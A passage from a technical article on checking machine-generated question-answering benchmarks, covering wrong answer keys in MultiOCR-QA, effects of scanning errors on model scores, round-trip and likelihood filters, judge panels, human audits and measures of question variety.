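The French gap is trivial. The German gap is 1,803 items, so either the filters removed fewer items than the paper reports or some removed items ended up back in the dataset.

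### The borrowed newspaper questions

In the February version, 10,000 of the 10,875 English items came from an earlier dataset by some of the same researchers. The published version counts only the 875 new ones. This probably explains why Llama 3.1 8B's "contains" score on clean English text rose from 59.3% to 63.7% between the two versions.

The earlier dataset had a different generator and much heavier filtering. For *ChroniclingAmericaQA*, Piryani, Mozafari and Jatowt (2024) started with American newspapers printed between 1800 and 1920 and scanned by the Library of Congress. They had no corrected text, so they split 8,419 pages into 250-word paragraphs and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to fix the spelling. They kept only the 163,021 paragraphs for which it returned a corrected version. An off-the-shelf tagger then marked names, dates and numbers as answers, and a small T5 model fine-tuned on SQuAD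 wrote 2.9 million questions for them.

Simple checks on the wording removed 1.2 million of these, catching duplicates, questions that gave away their own answer, and questions with unclear pronouns. A check on answer types removed another 1.2 million. The researchers trained a classifier to predict what kind of answer a question calls for, such as a person or a date, and discarded the item if the tagger had labelled the answer as something else. About one item in six passed every check, 487,000 in all.

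Type matching removes some items with wrong keys, such as a question that begins with "When" and has the key "Ada Lunn". But the faulty lighthouse item would pass this check too, because its key, 1887, is a date.

Another step replaced relative dates with absolute ones, using the newspaper's publication date. This should help a question make sense without its passage, but it can introduce mistakes. One of the paper's examples of a rewritten question asks how many subscribers Jackson lost "on October 60, 1832". Other questions, such as "Who was fined $1 by the mayor?", still depend entirely on the passage.

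The GPT-3.5 corrections are a further risk, because a model that repairs a damaged name may replace it with a different one. The item would then match the corrected paragraph but misstate what the newspaper printed. A small experiment in the 2025 paper suggests that this kind of damage is common. For 500 questions per language, Piryani and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, correct the raw passage before answering from it. In English, its exact-match score rose from 9.0% to 12.2%, but the share of responses containing the answer key fell from 45.6% to 42.8%. In French, that share fell from 41.4% to 29.6%. GPT-3.5 may have been more careful than Gemma, but nobody could check its newspaper corrections against a true text.

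Six graduate students rated 360 of the newspaper items, one student per item, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average scores were 4.24 for question readability, 4.29 for answer readability, 4.39 for relevance to the passage and 4.18 for lack of ambiguity. The students did not rate whether the answer was correct.

### The German answer keys

For MultiOCR-QA, people rated the correctness of 100 items per language. The average rating was 3.75 out of 5 in English, 3.30 in French and 1.59 in German.

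The German average is very low. If 1 was the lowest possible mark, as it was for the newspaper items, at most 19 of the 100 German items can have scored 4 or better. German makes up 78% of the dataset, so weighting the three averages by the number of items in each language gives only about 2.0 out of 5 for MultiOCR-QA as a whole.

It isn't clear why the German items are so much worse. The German generator had the fewest training examples. It also wrote the longest answers, averaging 5.6 words against 2.1 in English, even after the filter for long answers. The old spelling may also have contributed.

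The best score that any tested model achieved on clean German text was 17.7%, by the contains rule. Taken at face value, this means that a 70-billion-parameter model fails to find a short answer in a page of German more than four times out of five. The answer keys offer another explanation. By the earlier formula for a test with wrong keys, *a*(1 − *e*) + *m*·*e*, several very different models would score 17.7%:

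| Share of wrong keys (*e*) | Wrong keys reproduced (*m*) | Accuracy on sound items (*a*) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 25% |
| 80% | 10% | 48% |
| 80% | 0% | 88% |

Given the ratings, a value of *e* near 80% is plausible, though an average rating can't be converted directly into a share of wrong keys. So either a poor reader of German or a good one could have got this score.

Long keys lower the score too, because the contains rule gives no partial credit. If the key is a six-word phrase and the model outputs only the year, it scores zero, even if the year fully answers the question.

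Piryani and colleagues also report BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words in the response and the key, and gives partial credit for similarity. By this measure German looks no harder than English, with a best score of 67.1 for German and 66.9 for English. However, a high BERTScore is weak evidence that the German answers were right, because the score falls little when answers get worse. When Gemma read the raw German text instead of the clean text, the share of its responses that contained the key fell by 61%, but its BERTScore fell by only 5%.

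### What scanning errors did to the scores

The paper measures scanning errors with the *character error rate*:

character error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / characters in the correct text

If the software reads "Ada Lunn" as "Ada Luun", one character out of eight is wrong, counting the space, so the character error rate is 0.125. The *word error rate* is the same calculation with words, here one out of two. The mean character error rate was 0.05 for the French scans, 0.12 for the English and 0.28 for the German. The German mean word error rate was 0.87, partly because old German print uses a long form of the letter *s* that the software can mistake for an *f*.

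The table shows the percentage of responses that contained the key, first with the corrected passage and then with the raw one. All six models date from 2024.

| Tested model | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.0 → 46.0 | 54.8 → 43.0 | 15.9 → 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.7 → 51.7 | 51.4 → 41.3 | 15.4 → 5.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 58.1 → 46.2 | 52.6 → 42.1 | 11.6 → 4.5 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 57.7 → 48.7 | 48.3 → 39.0 | 11.2 → 4.6 |
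| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.9 → 50.4 | 54.0 → 43.2 | 17.7 → 6.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63.7 → 50.2 | 57.6 → 46.1 | 16.4 → 6.5 |

Every model did worse on the raw text in every language. The models lost about a fifth of their score in English and French, and around three fifths in German.

The researchers also sorted passages by how many insertions, deletions and substitutions each contained, to find out which errors matter most. They concluded that substitutions did the most harm in English and French, and deletions in German. This finding is less certain than the overall drop because a badly scanned page usually has many errors of all three kinds, and sorting real pages can't separate their effects the way deliberately adding one kind of error would.

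### Did the Llamas have an advantage?

Two of the tested models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, are related to the generator, so they may choose answers as it did and share its mistakes.

The English results look suspicious, though less so on closer inspection. On raw text, Llama 3.1 8B has the best contains score, ahead of models many times its size. On clean text, Llama 3.3 has the best contains score and the best BERTScore, but its contains lead is tiny. The published percentages fit a test of 518 questions, in which case Llama 3.3 got 331 right and both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 72B got 330. Its BERTScore lead is larger, at three points over Gemma, but could reflect a habit of answering briefly, since Llama 3.3 and Gemma also had the highest exact-match scores.

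Neither Llamas nor Qwens scored consistently higher when models of similar size were compared. On clean text, the smaller Llama scored 3.7 points higher than the smaller Qwen in English, but 3.5 lower in French and 0.5 lower in German. The larger Llama scored 0.2 points higher than the larger Qwen in English, 3.6 lower in French and 1.3 higher in German. A Llama wrote the French questions too, so if they strongly favoured other Llamas, one might expect some sign of it in the French scores. But the Qwens may be better at French, and the favouritism may have reduced their lead.

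Shared mistakes could matter most in German, because so many of the German keys are wrong. If 80% are wrong, Llama 3.3 could gain its whole 1.3-point lead over Qwen by matching the wrong keys at a rate 1.6 percentage points higher than Qwen does. It could also have gained the lead by reading German better. The scores are consistent with both explanations, so they neither show favouritism nor rule it out. Comparing the models on human-written questions about the same passages would help, because no Llama model would have written the test.

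### Comparing a model with itself

The paper's main question doesn't depend on which model is best. Suppose a model related to the one that wrote the questions would score 60% on a neutral test, an unrelated model would score 62%, and the related model gets a 4-point bonus from that relationship. The related model now scores 64% and appears to be better. If scanning errors lower its score by 10 points and the bonus stays the same, it scores 64% on clean text and 54% on raw text, so the measured drop is still 10 points.

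In general, if *A* is a model's score on a neutral test and *B* is its bonus, then

ranking: difference = (*A*₁ − *A*₂) + (*B*₁ − *B*₂)

clean against noisy: drop = (*A*_clean − *A*_noisy) + (*B*_clean − *B*_noisy)

In a ranking, the bonuses cancel only if both models are equally favoured, which is unlikely when just one is related to the generator. In the clean-against-noisy comparison, they cancel if noise doesn't change the model's bonus, which is more plausible because the model, question and key are the same both times. But if the bonus comes from relying on the same phrases as the generator, and the scanner has garbled those phrases, it might shrink from 4 points to 1. A true drop of 10 points would then be measured as 13.

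For Llama 3.3, scans look less harmful in German than in English if the drop is measured in points, but more harmful if it is measured as a percentage of the clean score. The model lost 13.5 points (21%) in English and 11.4 points (65%) in German. Wrong answer keys shrink the drop in points, because a model that can't score on an item can't lose points on it. They have little effect on the percentage, as long as the model rarely gives the same wrong answers. A constant bonus leaves the drop in points unchanged but shrinks the percentage, because the same loss is divided by a higher clean score.

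Piryani and colleagues sometimes mix the two kinds of comparison. They call Mixtral the most vulnerable model, and its scores are often the lowest. But scanning errors reduced its scores by the smallest percentage of any model in all three languages, both by the contains rule and by BERTScore.

Even a drop in scores free of favouritism can exaggerate how much noise harms a model's understanding, because the answer keys come from the corrected text. If the raw passage has "Ada Luun" and the model copies that, it scores zero despite finding the right line. To get credit, it must restore the original spelling, which is a useful skill but a different one from finding the answer.

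On the newspaper dataset, Llama 2 70B's responses contained the key for 48.4% of questions with the corrected paragraph but only 6.4% with the raw one. RoBERTa, a far smaller and older model that Piryani and colleagues had fine-tuned to copy answers out of a passage, got 40.4% exactly right on the raw text. Since RoBERTa can only copy, at least 40% of the keys must have been essentially intact in the raw text. All five large models in that test had similar drops, which suggests a problem with the prompts or the passages they received more than with the scanning errors.

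## Checking that a question can be answered and that its key is right

The filters behind MultiOCR-QA did not test whether the answer keys were right, and people rated its German keys 1.59 out of 5 on average. Automatic checks can remove many faulty items, but they miss faults that the checking model can't detect or would make itself.

A question is *answerable* if it has exactly one correct answer under the conditions of the test. A key is correct if it records that answer. Each of these invented items about the lighthouse has a different fault:

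| Question | Key | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| When was it finished? | 1887 | Not standalone: without the passage, nobody can tell what "it" is |
| When did the Harrow Point lighthouse open? | 1887 | Two defensible answers: builders finished it in 1887, and Lunn first lit it in 1888 |
| Who succeeded Ada Lunn as keeper? | Thomas Reed | The passage names no successor, so the generator made one up |
| In what year did Ada Lunn first light the lighthouse? | 1887 | Sound question, wrong key: it should be 1888 |

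The last item needs only a new key. The first two questions need rewording, either to name the lighthouse or to ask when builders finished it instead of when it opened. The developer has to drop the question about Lunn's successor unless they find another source that names the person.

Whether a question can be answered depends on what the model is allowed to use. "When was it finished?" can be answered open-book, because the passage describes only one thing that anybody finished, but not closed-book. If Lunn were a real keeper and a local history named her successor, a model trained on that history could answer the third question from memory, but a model limited to the passage could not. A developer therefore has to decide how the test will run before checking the items.

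Unanswerable questions can also be useful if they are deliberate. Every question in the original SQuAD has an answer in its paragraph, so a model trained on it always returns some span. SQuAD 2.0, from 2018, added more than 50,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote to look answerable even though the paragraph doesn't contain the answer. A model gets credit for these only by giving no answer. When a generated benchmark includes an unanswerable question by accident, a model that rightly declines to answer, as with the question about Lunn's successor, loses credit.

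### The round-trip filter

The best-known automatic check comes from Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*. They fine-tuned three copies of BERT on the same human-written questions and ran them in sequence:

1. An answer extractor reads a passage and picks a span, such as "1903" from a passage about baseball.
2. A question generator reads the passage and the span and writes a question, here "when did the red sox first go to the world series".
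3. An answering model reads the passage and the question, but not the chosen span, and returns its own answer.
4. If the two answers match, the item stays. Otherwise the filter discards it.

Of the four faulty lighthouse items, the filter should discard the sound question with the wrong key, because a competent answering model returns 1888. It should also discard the question about Lunn's successor, since the model is unlikely to make up the same name. The question about when the lighthouse opened stays if the answering model answers 1887, as the generator did. "When was it finished?" passes easily because the answering model can read the passage. A round-trip filter that uses the passage doesn't test whether a question is fit for closed-book testing.

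Some wrong keys also pass the filter. Suppose the generator writes "Who kept the Harrow Point light in 1925?" and records "Ada Lunn". Her 31 years as keeper would have ended in 1919, so the key is wrong. But she is the only person in the passage, so an answering model that has to return a span will probably return her name. Alberti and colleagues always took the answering model's best span, so their filter could not reject a question for having no answer in the passage.

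Good items can also fail this check. An exact comparison discards an item if its key is "3 March 1888" and the answering model returns "March 1888".

Alberti and colleagues generated 8 million items with models trained on SQuAD 2.0, and 2.4 million passed the filter. They generated another 8 million with models trained on Natural Questions, and 3.2 million passed. They then read 90 items themselves. Of the 46 that had passed, 39% were correct, compared with 16% of the 44 that had failed. The sample is small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

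The filter helped, but most of the items it kept were still faulty. They were nevertheless good training data. Answering models trained on filtered items and then on human-written ones did better than models that started with unfiltered items. The filtered items would have been close to useless as a benchmark, because if all the faults were wrong keys, a reader who answered every question correctly would have scored 39%. Current generators write far better items than a BERT model from 2019.

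### Why shared mistakes matter

Suppose a better generator writes 1,000 items, and 10% of the keys are wrong. The table compares two filters that each confirm 80% of the right keys. One confirms 5% of the wrong keys. The other makes many of the same mistakes as the generator, so it confirms 40% of the wrong keys.

| | Before filtering | Confirms 5% of wrong keys | Confirms 40% of wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
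| Right keys | 900 | 720 | 720 |
| Wrong keys | 100 | 5 | 40 |
| Items kept | 1,000 | 725 | 760 |
| Share of kept keys that are wrong | 10% | 0.7% | 5.3% |

In general, if *e* is the share of wrong keys before filtering, *r* the share of right keys that the filter confirms and *w* the share of wrong keys that it confirms, then

share wrong after filtering = *e*·*w* / (*e*·*w* + (1 − *e*)·*r*)

A developer who doesn't check any items by hand sees only how many items each filter keeps, 725 and 760, so the worse filter looks slightly better because it keeps more.

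The result is simpler when stated as a ratio of wrong keys to right ones. Filtering multiplies that ratio by *w*/*r*, so the filter's effect on the accuracy of the finished set depends only on *w*/*r*. This factor is 0.05/0.8, or one sixteenth, in the middle column and one half in the last.

Alberti and colleagues didn't report these rates, but their hand check and the 30% to 40% of items that passed suggest that the filter kept roughly 50% to 60% of the correct items and between a quarter and a third of the faulty ones. A faulty item was therefore about half as likely to pass as a correct one, the same ratio as in the pessimistic column. The estimate rests on only 90 items, so it could be far off.

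Shared training is a plausible reason for such a high ratio. The extractor, the question generator and the answering model all started from BERT and were trained on the same dataset. When comparing filters, Puri and colleagues also trained the generator and filter on the same half of SQuAD. If the examples taught both models that a building opens in the year it is finished, the filter would accept the generator's mistake every time. A filter from another developer, trained on different data, should share fewer mistakes, though a misleading passage can cause the same error in unrelated models.

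A developer can estimate *w* by planting errors and counting how many the filter accepts. One way is to replace some correct keys with another date or name from the same passage. Another is to pair a question with a different part of the same Wikipedia page, as Alberti and colleagues did to make unanswerable training questions. The filter probably catches planted errors more easily than the generator's own, so the real *w* will tend to be higher than the estimate.

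In the extreme case, the same model writes and filters the questions. Samuel and colleagues had GPT-4 answer each of its own questions again from the passage and kept a question only if the new answer matched the old one. This can catch a mistake that GPT-4 wouldn't repeat, but not a misreading that it makes consistently.

Filtering had a mixed effect on training. With one example in the prompt, it raised an answering model's exact-match score on COVID-19 questions from 30.8% to 31.9%, but lowered it on policy questions from 32.2% to 30.8%. With two examples, both scores fell slightly. Filtering also shrinks the training set, so we can't tell from these scores whether the remaining keys were more accurate.

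### The good items it loses

Puri and colleagues measured the effect of filtering more carefully by testing it on two kinds of items: those where people had chosen the answers and a model wrote the questions, and those where models did both. The table shows how many questions remained after filtering and the exact-match score of an answering model trained on them.

| Filtering | Human-chosen answers | Model-chosen answers |
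|---|---|---|
| None | 42,472 questions, 83.4% | 229,297 questions, 79.1% |
| Round-trip filter | 24,310 questions, 84.0% | 93,866 questions, 86.3% |
| Two questions per answer, then the filter | 47,772 questions, 85.6% | 184,992 questions, 87.1% |

With model-chosen answers, the filter raised the score by 7.2 points to 86.3%, the same as with human-written items. With human-chosen answers, it raised the score by only 0.6 points, because there was less to remove and the filter still discarded 43% of the questions. When Puri and colleagues trained an older answering model on these items, filtering lowered its score from 79.0% to 76.5%. They concluded that the filter was discarding questions about good answers. Some of the discarded questions must still have been bad, since a person had checked only the answers.

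The remedy was to write two questions for each answer, each with a different sampling method, and filter them separately, keeping any that passed. Of the human-chosen answers, 57% had a question that passed on the first attempt. If the two questions passed or failed independently, about 82% of the answers would have had at least one that passed. The older model's score rose to 81.7%.

A larger filter model also discarded fewer questions. With model-chosen answers and two questions per answer, a filter with 345 million parameters kept 144,322 questions, and one with 1.2 billion kept 184,992. The final score rose from 85.9% to 87.1%. Puri and colleagues suspect that the larger filter kept more valid questions because it could answer more of them.

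All these scores measure how useful the items were for training. In a benchmark, losing 40% of the good items matters mainly because the losses aren't random, since a developer can usually replace lost items easily. The filter discards questions that its own model can't answer, which makes the remaining test easier and may favour models that resemble the filter.

Writing a second question gives a difficult fact another chance, but repeated attempts also give bad items more chances to pass. Majurski and Matuszek suggest putting a checking model inside the generation loop, where it could catch missing information and poor grounding. If the generator rewrites a bad item until the checker accepts it, and the checker wrongly accepts 5% of bad versions, then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of the bad items get through within ten attempts. This assumes the attempts are independent, but limiting rewrites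 is sensible even if they are not.

### The generator's own confidence

Running a second model over every item takes time, and Shakeri and colleagues tried to avoid it. Their generator already computes a probability for each token it writes, so they used those probabilities as the filter. For a generator that writes the question first, the score is

score = Σ log p(a_t | a_1 … a_(t−1), question, passage)

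where a_t is the answer's t-th token. Suppose the generator gives the two tokens of "31 years" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.95. The score is ln 0.9 + ln 0.95 ≈ −0.16. For "When did the Harrow Point lighthouse open?", it might give "1887" a probability of only 0.55, because 1888 is nearly as plausible. That item scores −0.60 and ranks lower, as it should.

The sum leaves out the question, which is usually longer than the answer and would dominate the total. It also penalises long answers, because every extra token lowers it. Shakeri and colleagues tried averaging over the tokens instead and found that the sum worked slightly better.

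One study sampled ten items per passage and kept the five with the highest scores. For its two-pass generator, this filter raised the exact-match score on Natural Questions from 47.1% to 52.6%. The effect on biomedical questions is unclear, because the score without the filter was 46.9% and the paper's tables give both 46.7% and 48.4% for the score with it. For the generator that wrote question and answer in a single pass, filtering made the results slightly worse on both datasets.

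The likelihood filter did roughly as well as a round-trip filter. It was up to one point worse on Natural Questions and news articles, and slightly better on biomedical questions and film plots. That makes it an attractive shortcut for training data.

This filter is much less suitable for a benchmark because it keeps five of the ten items from every passage, however many are good. A cut-off score would avoid this, but Shakeri and colleagues found the scores too noisy. When they sorted items by score and averaged over groups of 200, higher scores went with better agreement between the key and a separate answering model. However, a cut-off high enough to keep only items with full agreement would have removed the vast majority. The filter also can't catch mistakes to which the generator gives a high probability. If the generator wrongly gives a 95% probability to Ada Lunn having kept the light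 in 1925, that item goes to the top of the list.

### Looking for a second right answer

A closed-book question has to have a single answer in the world as a whole, which no check against the passage can establish.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model that gets a fact wrong never stored it or can't recall it, which requires closed-book questions with one clear answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles. To check for other right answers, the researchers had Gemini answer each question using Google Search, then used another prompt to judge the response. They discarded a question if Gemini asked for clarification, offered several possible answers or gave an answer that depended on how the question was interpreted.

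This check removed 10.6% of the ordinary questions, even though earlier prompts had already told the model to make them specific and self-contained. It removed a further 13.1% of the remaining facts when applied to reversed questions, in which the original subject becomes the answer. One example starts from the fact that the film *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. Asking where the film premiered works well, but asking which film premiered at the festival also requires giving the director's name, because a festival shows many films. A generator that picks its answer first can easily write ambiguous questions, since it may pick the film as readily as the festival.

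Of the 5,000 candidate facts, about 2,200 passed all the automatic checks. The largest single loss, 31.5%, came from checking that the ordinary and reversed questions formed a valid and non-trivial pair, which most factoid benchmarks wouldn't need to do.

A search can reveal a second answer but can't prove that there isn't one. It works best for well-documented subjects and not at all for private documents. Calderon and colleagues' criteria are also about ambiguity, so a question with a clear answer but a wrong key needs another check.

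The researchers relied on people for this check and used models to choose which items people should read. They tested four frontier models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, and flagged a fact if all of them failed at least one of its ten questions. They removed 43 (18%) of the 237 flagged facts. They also found 3 errors (6%) among another 50 facts that three of the four models had got wrong. Unanimous failure is therefore a useful sign of a bad item, though most of the flagged facts were just hard.

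This method can miss wrong keys. If the generator records a popular misconception as the key and all four models give the same wrong answer, they appear to be correct and nobody reads the item. Such agreement is more likely because two of the four were Gemini models, like the generator. The check on flagged items therefore can't establish the finished benchmark's overall error rate, though that rate may well be as low as Calderon and colleagues believe.

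### Votes and panels

Another way to catch mistakes is to produce several answers or judgements and compare them. If a model gets a key wrong 10% of the time and three attempts are independent, at least two of them will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if all three depend on the same misreading, a majority vote will still be wrong 10% of the time.

Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) used such a vote in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* for questions about the text of Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Their generator drafts a detailed answer, a very short one and a balanced one, then picks the final key by majority. They describe the drafts as independent, but in the simplified prompt they published, the model writes all three in a single response. With that prompt, the model can see its earlier drafts while writing the later ones, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

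The later checks are stronger. One has a model answer the question without any document and discards the question if the model succeeds, because it would test memory instead of reading. Another gives a model the document with only the relevant part removed. If the model can still answer, the question doesn't depend on that part. These checks suit an open-book test, but the first is wrong for a closed-book test because it would discard every question about a fact the checking model knows.

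Finally, two people checked each answer and marked the place in the file that supported it, and a third settled any disagreement. Shaik and colleagues discarded items for which the annotators couldn't reliably find the evidence. Marking the supporting text is useful for factoid items too, because it makes annotators less likely to approve a key that merely sounds right.

A panel of judge models replaces the repeated answers with repeated verdicts, and the developer must choose how many objections are enough to remove an item. Suppose that each judge misses 20% of faulty items and objects to 5% of good ones, and that three judges make their mistakes independently:

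| Rule | Faulty items kept | Good items lost |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 20% | 5% |
| Two of three must object | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Any objection is enough | 0.8% | 14.3% |

Rejecting a question when any of the three judges objects removes more flawed questions than requiring a majority to object, but it also discards more good ones. If the judges always make the same mistakes, neither rule does better than a single judge.

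*CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) used the single-objection rule, rejecting a claim if any judge objected to it. The benchmark contains claims about databases, which a tested model must label as supported, contradicted or impossible to decide. GPT-5 wrote the claims, so the researchers kept OpenAI's models off the panel of judges and used small models from Microsoft, xAI and Mistral. Each judge saw the underlying question and its answer, and decided whether the claim's label was right and whether the claim made sense on its own. For undecidable claims, the judges also checked the type of claim and looked for leaked details of the database's structure. The researchers instructed the judges to reject anything they were unsure about.

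The panel removed about 14% of the claims. To test the panel, the researchers labelled 150 claims by hand and found four faulty ones, all of which the panel had rejected. They report this as 100% recall, but a panel that caught only half of all faulty claims would still catch four out of four about one time in 16.

None of the same 150 claims had a wrong label, so the test couldn't show whether the panel would catch the equivalent of a wrong key. People found fault with under 3% of the claims, which suggests that most of the panel's rejections were unnecessary. The panel objected to the labels of 5.6% of all claims, and many of those labels were probably correct.

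Theologitis and colleagues accepted this waste on purpose. They could also trust their labels, because each claim started from the result of a database query that people had written and checked. GPT-5 only had to turn that result into a claim. A factoid generator that reads prose has no such source of right answers, so its developer should expect more wrong keys and needs a panel that has been shown to find them.

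### What people find

Majurski and Matuszek did the most informative human audit of a generated benchmark. They had GPT-OSS-120B write questions from six open textbooks, then read 20 questions from each subject themselves. They counted a question as correct if it was well formed and its answer was right, and as supported if the source passage contained everything the question relied on.

| Subject | Correct | Fully supported |
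|---|---|---|
| Biology | 20 | 20 |
| Physics | 19 | 14 |
| Chemistry | 18 | 15 |
| Computer science | 18 | 18 |
| Mathematics | 18 | 18 |
| Psychology | 18 | 19 |
| Total, out of 120 | 111 | 104 |

The error rate is 7.5%, but with only 120 items the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 14%. Many items were correct but unsupported because the generator had added something true from memory, such as a formula missing from the passage. This does no harm in a closed-book test, but a model taking an open-book test would need outside knowledge to answer these items.

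At least four of the nine incorrect items had a fault in the question, not just in the key. Both faulty computer science questions referred to a text that the reader wouldn't have. One mathematics question left out necessary information, and another asked for an equation with a property that many equations have, so the key was only one of many right answers.

Even careful readers have to make debatable decisions. The reviewers rejected a key that gave chromium oxide as the protective layer on stainless steel, because the textbook called it only an oxide layer. The layer is chromium oxide, so a chemist would probably accept that part of the key, although the question had other problems. But the reviewers accepted a question that assumed Germany got 2.4% of its electricity from renewable sources in 2020, while noting that the textbook's table left out some renewables and that the answer was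 right only according to the table. The actual share was above 40%, so a tested model would lose credit for correctly disputing the premise.

The reviewers also called two of the 19 correct physics items degenerate, the one about Germany and one that refers to "the context". Counting both as faulty would leave 17 correct. An audit's error rate therefore depends on how strict the reviewers are and whether they have an open-book or a closed-book test in mind.

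Other generated benchmarks have similar or higher error rates. Reviewers judged 87.6% of the audited problems in *AutoCodeBench* (2025), a generated programming benchmark, to be valid, and the figure for YourBench was about 85%. Most of these items, including the textbook ones, are more complicated than factoid questions, where the answer is a short name or date and is easier to get right. But a small fine-tuned generator is weaker than the models that wrote these tests, as the German ratings for MultiOCR-QA suggest.

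### Why a model's scores can look better

Llama 4 Maverick also judged generated items for Majurski and Matuszek, and gave those from capable generators more than 9.5 out of 10 for correctness. That score isn't directly comparable with 111 out of 120 because the items were different. Llama 4 Maverick scored questions that generators other than GPT-OSS-120B wrote from passages in existing datasets. Nobody reports how it would have scored the 120 textbook items.

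The figures may not conflict. An average score doesn't show how many items are faulty. If a judge gives every sound item 10 and every faulty item 4, a set with 7.5% faulty items averages 9.55. If it gives the faulty ones 1, the average is still 9.3. A developer who needs to know how many keys are wrong should have the judge pass or fail each item and report the share that fail.

A model may also miss faults that people find, for several reasons. Llama 4 Maverick had the passage when it scored the answers, so a question like "When was it finished?" would seem clear. It scored clarity separately, whereas the human reviewers counted an unclear question as incorrect. It was also given the generator's explanation of why the key was right. A plausible explanation can lead a judge to repeat the generator's misreading, and a judge without one has to work out the answer itself. Llama 4 Maverick had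 also generated some of the items it scored.

Having the judge answer the question before it sees the key and explanation removes one of these problems, and using a judge unrelated to the generator reduces another. For a closed-book test, the judge should first decide, without seeing the passage, whether the question makes sense, then check the key against the passage.

These checks don't replace a human audit, but a useful audit can be fairly small. If reviewers read 100 randomly chosen items and find no wrong keys, the true rate of wrong keys is probably below 3%. Measuring a rate of about 5% to within two percentage points takes around 450 items. The sample must be random, because items that models disagree about are more likely to contain errors and would make the estimate too high. A developer with time to review 500 items could choose most of them at random and the rest from questions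 that every strong model gets wrong.

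## Checking the set as a whole: variety, coverage and difficulty

A benchmark made entirely of sound questions can still be a poor test. If all 500 questions ask for dates, the score shows little about how a model handles names or places. If every tested model gets at least 498 of them right, the score hardly separates the models.

Researchers often use the word "diversity" for several properties of a set. Four of them matter for factoid items: varied wording, varied types of question, coverage of the source text and varied difficulty. A set can have some of these and lack others, as in these invented sets of 100 items:

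| Set | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Every question asks for a date, in different words each time | Varied wording | Varied question types |
| Questions about names, dates, places and numbers, all from the first chapter of a book | Varied question types | Coverage |
| One question from each page, always beginning "In what year did" | Coverage | Varied wording and question types |
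| Varied questions from every chapter, all of which every tested model gets right | Varied wording, varied question types and coverage | Varied difficulty |

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) gives a real example of this, though from survey answers. The survey asked people how they wanted drone operators to handle their data. Model-written answers mentioned a median of four themes, compared with one for people's answers, partly because the model-written answers were longer. But they were also more alike in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for people's answers.

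### Measuring variety in the wording

The usual measures count repeated *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) defines *n-gram diversity* as a sum of four ratios, for runs of one to four words:

n-gram diversity = Σ (distinct n-grams / all n-grams), for n = 1 to 4

A set with no repetition at all scores 4. Counting n-grams within each question, two pairs of lighthouse questions score as follows:

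| Questions | Answers | N-gram diversity |
|---|---|---|
| When was the Harrow Point lighthouse finished? When was the Harrow Point lighthouse first lit? | 1887; 3 March 1888 | 2.52 |
| When was the Harrow Point lighthouse finished? In what year did builders complete the Harrow Point lighthouse? | 1887; 1887 | 3.32 |

The pair that asks for the same fact twice gets the higher score. *Self-BLEU*, the average BLEU score between each question and the others, has the same problem because two paraphrases share few word sequences and so look different.

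*Mean cosine similarity* is better at detecting paraphrases. An embedding model turns each question into a vector, a list of numbers, and gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. For two vectors *u* and *v*,

cosine similarity = *u*·*v* / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The cosine similarity of two questions' embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. The measure for the whole set is the average over all pairs, which hides duplicates. If 500 questions have a mean similarity of 0.25, adding an exact copy of each raises the mean only to 0.251, because each question has one copy among 999 others. A developer can find copies by looking up each question's closest match. The average also depends heavily on the subject, since questions about one lighthouse resemble each other even when they cover different facts.

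Text length can also distort these comparisons. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* tested the measures on news summaries and found that scores based on the share of distinct words or n-grams depended strongly on length, while self-BLEU did not. It recommends reporting self-BLEU together with the repetition of long n-grams and the *compression ratio*, the size of a text file divided by its size after compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio means little variety. Some papers use the opposite convention, including *SPA* (2026), which measures variety in rewritten articles and treats a lower ratio as a sign of more repetition. *SPA* also cuts every text to 100 words before comparing them. Cutting doesn't suit short questions, but a developer can at least compare sets with the same number of questions and a similar average length.

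### What models ask when nobody specifies

In *Can LLMs Ask Good Questions?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave four models the same 256 Wikipedia passages and asked each for four self-contained questions per passage. They compared these with human-written questions from TriviaQA and HotpotQA, using GPT-4o to sort all the questions into types.

Between 34% and 40% of the human-written questions asked who someone was or who did something, compared with 9% to 15% of the models' questions. Requests for a description or explanation made up at most 3% of the human-written questions but 27% to 45% of the models'. The shortest adequate answers to the models' questions averaged 7 to 14 words, while the human-written answers averaged about two. The models' questions also varied less in length. Two other versions of the prompt produced much the same mix of question types.

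None of those prompts specified short answers, so requesting factoid questions should change the mix, as should fine-tuning on selected SQuAD records. The mix still needs checking, since the new questions can be just as narrow, for example mostly about dates.

A question set may lack variety even when each question looks fine on its own. Majurski and Matuszek had each generator list the topics in a passage before writing questions, so that it wouldn't ask only about the most obvious facts. Most of the generated sets were about as varied as the human questions, measured by mean cosine similarity. GPT-4.1's questions were clear, correct and well supported by the passages, but less varied. The passages can't explain the difference, because every generator worked from the same ones. It could come from repeated phrasing or from a tendency to ask about similar facts, which mean cosine similarity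 doesn't distinguish.

### Building variety in

A developer can specify the variety in advance. Filice, Karnin and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana*, describe a tool that does this in four steps:

1. It draws one option at random from each of several lists, with probabilities the developer can set. The lists cover the kind of question, its phrasing and the kind of person asking.
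2. It picks a document.
3. A language model writes three questions with answers that fit the chosen options.
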